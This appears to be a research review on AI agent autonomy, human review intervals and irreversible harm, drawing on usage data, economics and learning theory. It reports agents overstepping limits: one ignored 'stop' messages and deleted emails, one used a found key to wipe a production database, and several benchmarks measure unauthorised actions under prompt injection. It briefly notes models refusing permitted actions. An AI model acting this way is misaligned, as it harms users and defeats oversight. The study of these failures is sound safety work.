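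According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving but were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A time horizon in hours for a late-2026 model therefore needs a wide margin of error and applies mainly to work that a computer can check.

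### Do agents get less autonomy than they can handle?

Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It noted that long turns grew steadily, without jumping when each new model was released, which suggests that users were catching up with existing abilities. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cited the gap between METR's five-hour figure and its own 42-minute figure.

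The comparison with METR is the weakest of the three. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does "not attempt to reason across these metrics", yet the main text concludes from them that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The staff figures are better evidence, although Claude judged which tasks succeeded and Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

Whether a model can "handle" a task also depends on the consequences of failure. A model that fails half the time on five-hour tasks may still be useful to a programmer who can throw away a bad result, but few people would let it make payments with that failure rate. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, and a company can have good reason to limit an agent's autonomy, as ExxonMobil does with its agent for repairing drilling data.

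If there is an overhang, feedback distance could grow quickly even if models didn't improve, because people could change their settings. Anthropic's figures suggest this was already happening as users gained experience.

### Usage since February

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) counted how many actions Claude took per user prompt in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The average was around 10, but some prompts led to more than 100. Claude took about 5 actions per prompt for users it rated as novices at the task, and about 12 for those it rated as experts.

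People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt. The study excludes the sessions with the least human involvement, which are non-interactive ones where nobody types prompts. Anthropic calls non-interactive use "a substantial share of activity" but has yet to develop a way to measure it.

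OpenAI published figures for its own agent, Codex, in the same month. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up how long each user's agents were active in a day. On 11 June 2026, the total was 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee using Codex and about 71 hours for employees at the 99th percentile. A total can exceed 24 hours because each agent's time is added separately, even when several run at once. In the week before 11 June, nearly 29% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point, while about two thirds of users outside the company never had more than one.

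A daily total of 71 hours could come from three agents running almost around the clock or from ten agents running for about seven hours each while their owner corrects them every few minutes, and the feedback distances would be very different. Johnston and colleagues count pauses of up to 30 minutes but exclude longer ones, which mostly occur when an agent is waiting for its user. They also exclude non-interactive runs.

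OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) looks at the size of the tasks instead. By May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Like METR's horizon, these estimates measure human working time. They cover what users asked for, whether or not Codex completed it, and OpenAI treats them as directional rather than precise.

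Single long runs show how long agents can work without people, but not how common such runs are. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Codex worked for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code for a design tool. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Both runs lasted far longer than the 45 minutes that was the extreme of ordinary use in January.

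These results are hard to combine into one trend because Anthropic reports the length of a turn, OpenAI reports hours per day, and neither figure can be converted into the other. Lassiter and Bent note that there is no standard repository of methods for evaluating agents.

### Scoring an agent without running it

All of these figures depend on records that only the companies hold and that exist only after the agents have acted. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) proposed inspecting an agent's orchestration code instead, which can be done before the agent is switched on. This code is the ordinary software that passes information to the model and carries out its instructions.

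The scoring covers two attributes, impact and oversight. Impact depends on the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. Oversight depends on whether exchanges between agents have a fixed limit, whether the software consults a person, and what a person can see of its work. Each of these five factors gets a rating of low, middle or high autonomy.

Much of the scoring depends on particular settings. In AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only to decide when to stop, or never. Another determines whether the code runs in a container, which protects the rest of the machine by isolating the code.

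Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight could take arbitrary actions by running code, seven never consulted the user, and all ten had logs. Agreement among the researchers was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, but only 0.47 for what a person can see and 0.30 for actions. Actions were hard to score partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework.

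Human involvement is also hard to score. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one subagent that involves a person and others that work without one, but Dream Team was scored as never consulting the user and GraphRAG as always consulting them. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and suggest that the answer depends on what the actions are.

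The Automaton would score high on most of these items because it can run arbitrary commands, its loop has no fixed number of rounds, and its creator has no command for approving actions in advance. It would get a middle score for observability because it keeps logs. But someone scoring it from the code alone could not tell whether its creator ever reads those logs, or how the agent behaves when its money runs low.

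### Which parts of feedback distance the measures capture

| Measure | Part of feedback distance it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Turn duration (Anthropic) | Time, from start to stop | Whether anyone watched, and how soon they looked afterwards |
| Actions per prompt (Anthropic) | Actions | Sessions in which nobody types prompts |
| Auto-approval and interruptions (Anthropic) | Some of visibility and effect | What the user understood, and whether stepping in prevented anything |
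| Classified tool calls (Anthropic) | Some of effect, through the irreversible share | How calls add up over a job |
| Daily running time (Johnston and colleagues) | Time, as a total | The gap between one human signal and the next |
| Time horizon (METR) | None; it measures capability | Everything about how people use the agent |
| Code inspection (Cihon and colleagues) | Possible actions, visibility and effect | What people and agents do once the agent is running |

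Existing measurements cover time and actions best, at least for programming with a person at the keyboard. Visibility is much harder to measure, since a log or an approval shows that information was available but not that anyone understood it. The 0.8% figure is only a start on measuring effect, because whether a person can still undo an action depends on both what the action was and when they find out about it.

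None of these measures covers voice, the ability of people other than the owner to correct an agent. Anthropic's data may obscure it, because a person whose message an agent is moderating can be counted as human involvement despite having no say over the agent. Shi and DiFranzo's survey of published safeguards comes closest, but it only counts documents. To measure voice, researchers would have to find people affected by an agent, such as a passenger whose trip an AI booking agent cancelled, and ask whether they knew what had happened, whether they objected, and whether anyone corrected it in time.

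## When human review can prevent irreversible harm

Whether human review can prevent permanent damage depends on what the agent did and on how long the damage stays repairable. Irreversibility comes in degrees:

- Restorable: somebody can put everything back as it was, for example by copying a deleted file from a backup.
- Costly to undo: somebody can repair the damage at a price, such as the fee for cancelling a ticket the agent should not have booked.
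- Permanent for one person or firm: a company loses the only copy of its records, or a stranger keeps its money, while everyone else carries on.
- Permanent for humanity: no person or institution is left that could put things right.

Buterin's "irreversible anti-human outcome" would be permanent for humanity, and evidence about lost files does not necessarily apply to it. How irreversible a harm is also depends on who has to repair it. A cloud provider that keeps backups can restore a deleted photo, but a user who cannot reach anyone at the provider may lose it for good.

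Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions in a similar way. Reading a web page changes nothing, creating a file can be undone exactly, a mistaken email can be partly made up for with a correction, and a settled payment can't be undone. They conclude that once an agent has done something its user no longer wants, a better model can't remove the need to make up for it, but different tools can, such as a booking service that lets the agent cancel.

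*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone saved the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message sent to a customer fails the last condition even if the agent deletes it a minute later.

Mistakes also get harder to undo as other people build on them. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file, followed by a colleague's edit. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method, which compared the saved copy with the current file, kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in different paragraphs but left the file unchanged if both had changed the same line. The test used only a few short files, so it shows that the problem exists but not how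 common it is.

Irreversible actions are hard to identify in advance. In a draft list of 536 tools that agents can use, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 115 (about 21%) as irreversible, whereas Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions in its sample that way. The figures are compatible, since agents may rarely use the irreversible tools, and the draft list counts every message to an outsider as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools with an AI's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft label and 67 were more severe. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count what outsiders might notice.

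### Why keeping options open has value

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that when a decision can't be undone, such as permanently developing a piece of land, the prospect of learning more later is a reason to wait. Claude Henry published the same result that year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short version with two periods. Let B(0) be the later benefit of leaving the land alone and B(1) the later benefit of developing it. Both are uncertain now, but the owner will know them by the second period. The value of keeping the choice open is

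option value = E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for an owner who learns the facts and then chooses. The second is the result for an owner who has to choose on averages alone. The first is never smaller, because an owner who knows the facts can always do what the uninformed owner would have done.

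Suppose an agent proposes deleting a company's archive. There is a 10% chance that the company will need the archive, which would then be worth $5,000, and long-term storage costs $600. Keeping the archive is worth 0.1 × 5,000 − 600 = −$100 on average, and deleting it is worth $0, so a company that had to decide today would delete it. But if the company can wait a month for $20, and will know by then whether it needs the archive, it can keep the archive only if needed, for a gain of $4,400. The option value is 0.1 × 4,400 = $440, or $420 after paying for the month, even though the company is not averse to risk.

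If the company learns nothing during the month, it simply loses $20 by waiting. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise says that this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Pausing an agent for human review is therefore worth the delay if the reviewer can find out something that might change the decision, but not if a manager approves everything without reading it.

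The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Much of what people know about agents comes from running them, which is roughly the case Nader Dabit made for the Automaton. If only a trial can provide the information, people learn nothing by waiting, and a small, reversible trial may be better than either waiting or going ahead in full. Delay can also be harmful in itself. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that postponing a beneficial action very often loses significant value.

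The original result covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits that grow in proportion to the amount developed, but how much an agent may do without approval is usually a matter of degree. Earlier work had found many exceptions for choices of degree. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the result still holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. People also seem to behave roughly as the result predicts. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports strong support for Henry's prediction that someone who expects more information later will commit less now.

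### Illustration 1: errors at a constant rate

Option value explains why a pause can be worthwhile, but not how often people should review an agent's work. Three simple models, with numbers invented for illustration, help answer the second question. In each, an agent runs for a month (720 hours), and a person reviews its work every T hours.

Suppose an agent has a 0.0001 chance per hour of sending money to a stranger who keeps it, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. This chance per hour is the hazard rate. Over a 30-day month (720 hours), the expected number of such payments is 0.072, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.072), or about 7%.

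The chance of a first bad payment does not depend on how often somebody reads the log. Somebody who reads it every hour rather than every week finds out about the payment sooner and may stop the agent before it makes a second one. A check before each payment can also prevent the first. If the reviewer catches 90% of bad payments before the money leaves, the chance of losing any money falls to about 0.7%.

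One proposal was that agents fail at a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Minutes here are measured by how long a person would need for the work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter fewer. Under the model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The tasks it completes 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, that would be about ten minutes.

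Ord's data concern whether agents completed tasks in tests. Most failed tasks do no lasting damage, so irreversible errors could be far less common than failures and could follow a different pattern.

### Illustration 2: errors that grow more likely without correction

If the agent misreads an instruction early on and builds each later step on the misreading, it drifts further from what its owner wanted the longer nobody corrects it. A simple model of this is a hazard rate of a × t, where t is the number of hours since the last correction.

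Between two reviews the expected number of errors is the area under that rising line, aT²/2. A period of H hours contains H/T such intervals, so the total is

expected errors = aHT/2

With a = 0.00001 per hour squared and H = 720 hours, that gives 0.0036 errors with hourly review, 0.0864 with daily review (24 times as many), and about 2.6 with no review until the end of the month.

The formula assumes that the reviewer notices and fully corrects the agent's drift at every review. If a daily reviewer succeeds only half the time, at random, the expected number of errors over the month rises from 0.0864 to about 0.25. A real agent may also have a constant hazard on top of the growing one, and more frequent review would not reduce the constant part.

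It is unclear whether agents' hazard rates rise, fall or stay constant during a task. By 2026, Ord had changed his mind and thought they probably decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a time-horizon curve cannot determine which is true. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents will fail at most of the hard ones even when they are fairly short, so successes on longer tasks will come mainly from the easy ones. The curve then flattens as if the hazard were falling, even if it is constant within every task, and a rising hazard can produce the same curve.

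Running an agent several times on the same task provides some of the missing information. Zhao cites an anonymous analysis of METR's data that used repeated runs to account for differences between tasks and found rising hazards. But such results show changes within a task only if the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work on its own. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao found that accuracy on the same first steps fell when the total number of steps doubled. The longer lists of information in the prompt seemed to explain much of the drop.

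None of this measures *a*, the rate at which an agent's errors increase after a person corrects it. Researchers could measure it by correcting agents at randomly chosen intervals and comparing their later error rates.

### Illustration 3: a limited time to recover

Many mistakes can be repaired only for a limited time, called here the recovery window, w. For example, a bank may be able to recall a transfer for a few hours, and a server may keep deleted files for a month.

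If errors are spread evenly between reviews, an error is found too late when it happens more than w hours before the next review. For T greater than w, the share of errors found too late is

share found too late = 1 − w/T

With a six-hour window and daily review, the reviewer finds 1 − 6/24, or 75%, of errors too late. If the time between reviews is no longer than the window, the reviewer finds every error in time. The formula assumes the reviewer recognises each error and repairs it immediately, so real reviews need to be somewhat more frequent.

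If the hazard grows between reviews, as in the second illustration, errors cluster shortly before the next review. The share found too late is then (1 − w/T)², or about 56% with the same six-hour window and daily review. Daily review would still allow more errors in total than hourly review.

### Does a longer feedback distance mean more irreversible harm?

| Time between reviews | Constant hazard: expected errors in a month | Growing hazard: expected errors in a month | Six-hour window: share of errors found too late |
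|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.072 | 0.0036 | 0% |
| 6 hours | 0.072 | 0.0216 | 0% |
| 24 hours | 0.072 | 0.0864 | 75% |
| 5 days | 0.072 | 0.432 | 95% |

Buterin's claim that a longer feedback distance makes irreversible outcomes more likely holds for only some kinds of error. If the agent drifts without correction, the likelihood rises in direct proportion to the distance. If errors can be reversed only within a limited recovery window, the distance makes no difference until it exceeds that window, after which the share of permanent losses rises steeply and then levels off. A company with a six-hour window that switched from reviewing every five days to reviewing daily would still find three quarters of the errors too late.

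The claim fails when errors occur at a constant rate and are immediately permanent, if people shorten the distance only by reading the log more often. A signal before the agent acts helps in such cases. Buterin's later proposal that people decide beforehand which actions need confirmation fits these cases better than his original phrase does.

People can prevent some irreversible harm without watching the agent more closely. They can require approval only for actions that nobody could undo, and review the rest periodically. They can also extend the time in which an action can be undone. If that time is 30 hours instead of six, daily review finds every error in time. Holding outgoing payments for a day gives people time to cancel payments they couldn't otherwise reverse, and Zhai and colleagues similarly suggest arranging work so that irreversible steps come late. *POLAR* (2026) describes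 software that works out how to undo an action and shows the user the steps before they approve the action.

Requiring approval before risky actions can also interrupt harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often this would happen by applying different rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained prompt injection attacks. A rule that distinguished only between reading and changing things would have required 1,895 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs and paused the harmful action in 18 of 29 attacks. A rule based on severity would have required 1,087 requests in the harmless runs but paused the harmful action in 9 of the 29 attacks.

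A third rule also paused the agent when it had read data and was about to do something that could send that data out. It would have caught all 29 attacks with only nine more requests than the first rule. The improvement depended entirely on counting a visit to a web page as a possible way of leaking data. No real person answered the requests. Asking for approval prevents harm only if the person recognises the bad action, so the 90% in the first illustration may be optimistic.

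### Learning when to ask for help

Ideally, an agent would ask for help only when it needed to, and less often as it learned. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is possible. The paper uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle.

At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff of a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent tries to make this product as large as possible. Its regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

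regret = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

where m is the mentor's payoff at each step and p is the agent's.

The product matters because small risks accumulate. In the usual theory of online learning, where an algorithm learns as it acts, success means the average shortfall per step tends to zero. An algorithm can meet that standard while making any number of mistakes, provided they become rarer. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total shortfall to tend to zero.

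The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life we find out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor and from the assumption, called local generalization, that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would choose there. The difference in safety is at most the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant, L.

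Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the rate at which an agent asks for help tends to zero, there are environments in which its regret tends to 1, the worst possible value. The agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in these environments, even though the mentor would be perfectly safe.

In the proof, Plaut and colleagues construct such an environment by representing each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and dividing this range into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in another, so it has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked for help.

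For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent will guess in at least 9,000 sections and be wrong in about half of them, which means about 450,000 risky actions. Each carries on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is about 1 in 77,000. This is a worst case, and an agent that rarely asks might do well in a safer environment.

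### When asking less is safe

The environment in the proof is so hard because the mentor's choices follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a much better result if the mentor follows a rule from a known, learnable set, meaning one simple enough for examples to narrow down.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the rules in the set can produce every possible combination of answers. Suppose the mentor approves deleting any file older than a certain number of days, and the agent does not know the number. For a single file, either answer is possible. But no such rule approves deleting the newer of two files and refuses the older, so the VC dimension is 1. In the impossible environment, the VC dimension grows without limit.

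A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the proof needs a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite. In either case, an algorithm exists whose regret and rate of asking both tend to zero as the number of steps grows. At each step it works roughly as follows:

1. It gives each candidate rule a weight and picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights.
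2. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor, and then reduces the weight of every rule that would have chosen differently.
3. Before acting on its chosen rule, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks.

The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm from each. Learning from the mentor's answers keeps mistakes rare. Asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake, because local generalization guarantees that an action the mentor took in a similar situation is not much worse than the right one. The algorithm uses a stricter standard of similarity for longer runs, so the harm from each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows, and the total harm tends to zero. The agent still asks a limited number of questions, because only so many situations can all be unlike one another.

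This result compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it does not fully account for actions that lead to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to environments where each action affects what comes next and nobody resets the agent. In the paper's example, an agent faces two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and has no safe way to choose if it can learn only by trying them.

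In the extended version, the agent also has to do useful work. Its regret is the difference between the reward it collects and the reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting point. An agent that takes the wrong door therefore adds to its regret at every later step, even if it acts as well as it can from there.

The proof first converts an ordinary learning algorithm, which receives the right answer at every step, into one that receives it only on request. It then adds a rule to request the answer in unfamiliar situations, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also collects nearly as much reward as the mentor.

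In the last stage, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts: the loss from being in worse situations than the mentor would be in, and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's own situations. Their sum is at most (T + 1) times the regret for catastrophe. That regret tends to zero, so the average loss per step does too. The rate of asking also tends to zero.

### Which assumptions fail for deployed agents

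The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If a mentor is 99.99% safe per decision, their chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe is about 37%, and an agent that matches them perfectly has the same chance. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better to avoid applications where none exists. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, but the owner of an agent running overnight may be asleep. The mentor's judgement may also leave out harm to outsiders, such as a passenger whose trip a booking agent cancels.

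Recognizing unfamiliar situations is probably the hardest requirement. The algorithm has to measure exactly how similar the current situation is to earlier ones, and the 2025 paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. This is especially difficult on computers, where a command that harmlessly deletes a test database can destroy a company's records if a single setting points to the real database instead. Local generalization can still hold if the agent represents the two cases as very different, but the agent has to know which details matter. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not ask at the right moments.

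The theory also assumes that the mentor follows one fixed rule, that the agent knows the set of possible rules, and, in the 2025 version, that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. A real owner may change their mind. If an administrator switches off the backups on Tuesday and the agent cannot see this, it can no longer safely rely on Monday's approval to delete a file. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by using prompt injection to make a dangerous situation look familiar.

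Even if every assumption holds, the agent may need help for a very long time. The guaranteed upper limit on how often it asks falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. With ten features, halving this limit takes about four million times as many steps. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues expect that training the agent on existing data first could greatly improve the rate, but they do not consider their algorithm ready for practical use.

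The theory centers on a mentor who answers before the agent acts, but the Automaton's design doesn't provide one. Under its constitution, the Automaton must not act when it is unsure whether an action would do harm. That rule could work if doing nothing were always safe and the agent could tell when it was unsure. But keeping options open by waiting is useful only if the agent will learn something in the meantime, and the Automaton's balance keeps falling while it waits.

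## Evidence that agents left alone do more harm

Plenty of evidence shows that agents sometimes do things their users did not permit. Far fewer experiments test whether they do so more often the longer people leave them alone. Buterin's claim depends partly on the answer, because frequent review makes errors rarer only if errors become more likely without correction.

### An inbox and a database

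In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, connected the agent program OpenClaw to her main email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshots, which show the agent running one command after another to trash old emails. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was on.

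Yue had authorised the agent only to make suggestions. Nobody has published how many commands ran before she noticed, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. She may have come close to stopping it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", which her longer messages may not have triggered. Yue's posts do not say whether she recovered the emails, but she could probably restore most of them, because the commands in her screenshots moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

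The other accident happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the company's staging (testing) environment. The founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in a post that the hosting company ETC Maryland reproduces. The agent ran into a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access key in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, shows the same request.

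Nobody had asked for a deletion. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records and emails.

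Crane wrote his post while Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable. By 27 April Railway had restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The loss was harmful but not permanent, and only because Railway could restore the data when PocketOS could not.

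Neither accident happened simply because an agent was left alone for too long. Yue noticed the problem and could read the commands as they ran, but her messages had no effect. At PocketOS, a single action did the harm, so even someone reading the log every minute would have been too late. A required confirmation or a key with fewer permissions could have prevented it, and so could someone who was watching when the agent searched an unrelated file for a key.

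Yue's accident suggests one way longer runs could be more dangerous. She explained that her inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which an agent's software shortens a long history to fit the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process, so the agent acted without it, even though she had given it only a short time before. The cause was the amount of text rather than the number of hours, but longer runs usually produce more text.

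Accidents like these show what can happen but not how often, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing goes wrong. Fifty public accidents in a year could mean that one risky job in a thousand goes wrong, or one in ten million. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue's agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. She called the move to her real inbox a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Few people would have heard about the weeks of testing if the agent had worked well on her real inbox too.

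### How often agents exceed their authorisation in tests

To measure how often agents go beyond their instructions, researchers have to run many agents on known tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* with the AuthorizationBench test. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and rebuilt them as tasks in a simulated environment. They then expanded these to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent.

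Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one example, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. The environment doesn't block unauthorised actions, and the agent can always complete the task without them.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort in three frameworks (the software that runs a model in a loop). Each of the 24 combinations attempted every task once, making 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged what the agents had done, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authorisation.

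The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's framework. The rate for everyday errands could be much lower, because every task derives from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and each puts the agent under some pressure to overstep. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. On the other hand, the test misses any unauthorised action that isn't on its list.

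Agents that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of tasks but overstepped in roughly 15%, 18% and 24% of runs. Across the 24 combinations, the correlation between completing tasks and overstepping was zero. Agents also completed the task in 1,209 of the 1,315 runs in which they overstepped, so a user who checked only for completion would have found nothing wrong in 92% of those runs.

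More reasoning did not reliably help either. The overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more reasoning, from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

The agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in the source of the pressure. The agents overstepped 17.6% of the time when someone had planted malicious instructions or a forged approval, and 23.5% of the time when the pressure was innocent, such as a vague request or a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. This may be because developers train models to recognise planted instructions, whereas an inconvenient procedure doesn't look suspicious. It also isn't clear that the agents were more careful when overstepping would do direct harm. In 91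 other pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

A smaller set of repeated runs suggests that overstepping depends heavily on the situation. Each of the 24 combinations attempted 30 of the tasks three times, and in 24.3% of these 720 cases the agent overstepped at least once. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47% (1 − 0.808³). The same agent therefore tended to behave the same way each time it attempted the same task. This favours checking agents at particular kinds of decision rather than at regular intervals, provided somebody can identify those decisions in advance.

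*DelegationBench* (2026) points out that AuthorizationBench measures only one kind of error, overreach, and only when agents act, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score for authorisation. *DelegationBench* also cites a study in which models often refused actions that looked risky even though the user had permitted them.

### Overeager coding agents

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in programming a few months earlier, in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They call an agent overeager if it does more than a harmless request calls for. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder. It contains two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in this example deleted the passwords.

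Testing agents for overeager behavior is difficult because telling an agent exactly what it may touch can reveal how it is supposed to behave. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two otherwise identical versions, one with a statement of what the agent was allowed to do and one without. Removing the statement raised the rate of overeager runs in Claude Code from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a larger set where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the agent's permissions at the start therefore helped, though how much probably depends on the task.

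For the main test, they generated 500 scenarios and checked each with three scripted agents: cautious, moderate and overeager. They kept a scenario only if the cautious script set off fewer of its traps than the overeager one. They then made about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models, and used fixed rules instead of an AI judge to identify overeager runs. A person checked a sample of 50 runs and found that the rules missed no overeager run, but about a quarter of the runs the rules flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. The published rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

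A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of runs across four agent products and five models. It builds its scenarios to draw out the behaviour, so this figure is not the rate in everyday use either, even though it is close to Zhang and colleagues' 19.2%.

### Do agents that ask first overstep less?

Both main studies have some evidence on whether human feedback during a task reduces overstepping. In AuthorizationBench, agents could contact a simulated user at any time, and did so before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, effort level and subject area, and found that the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent contacted the user.

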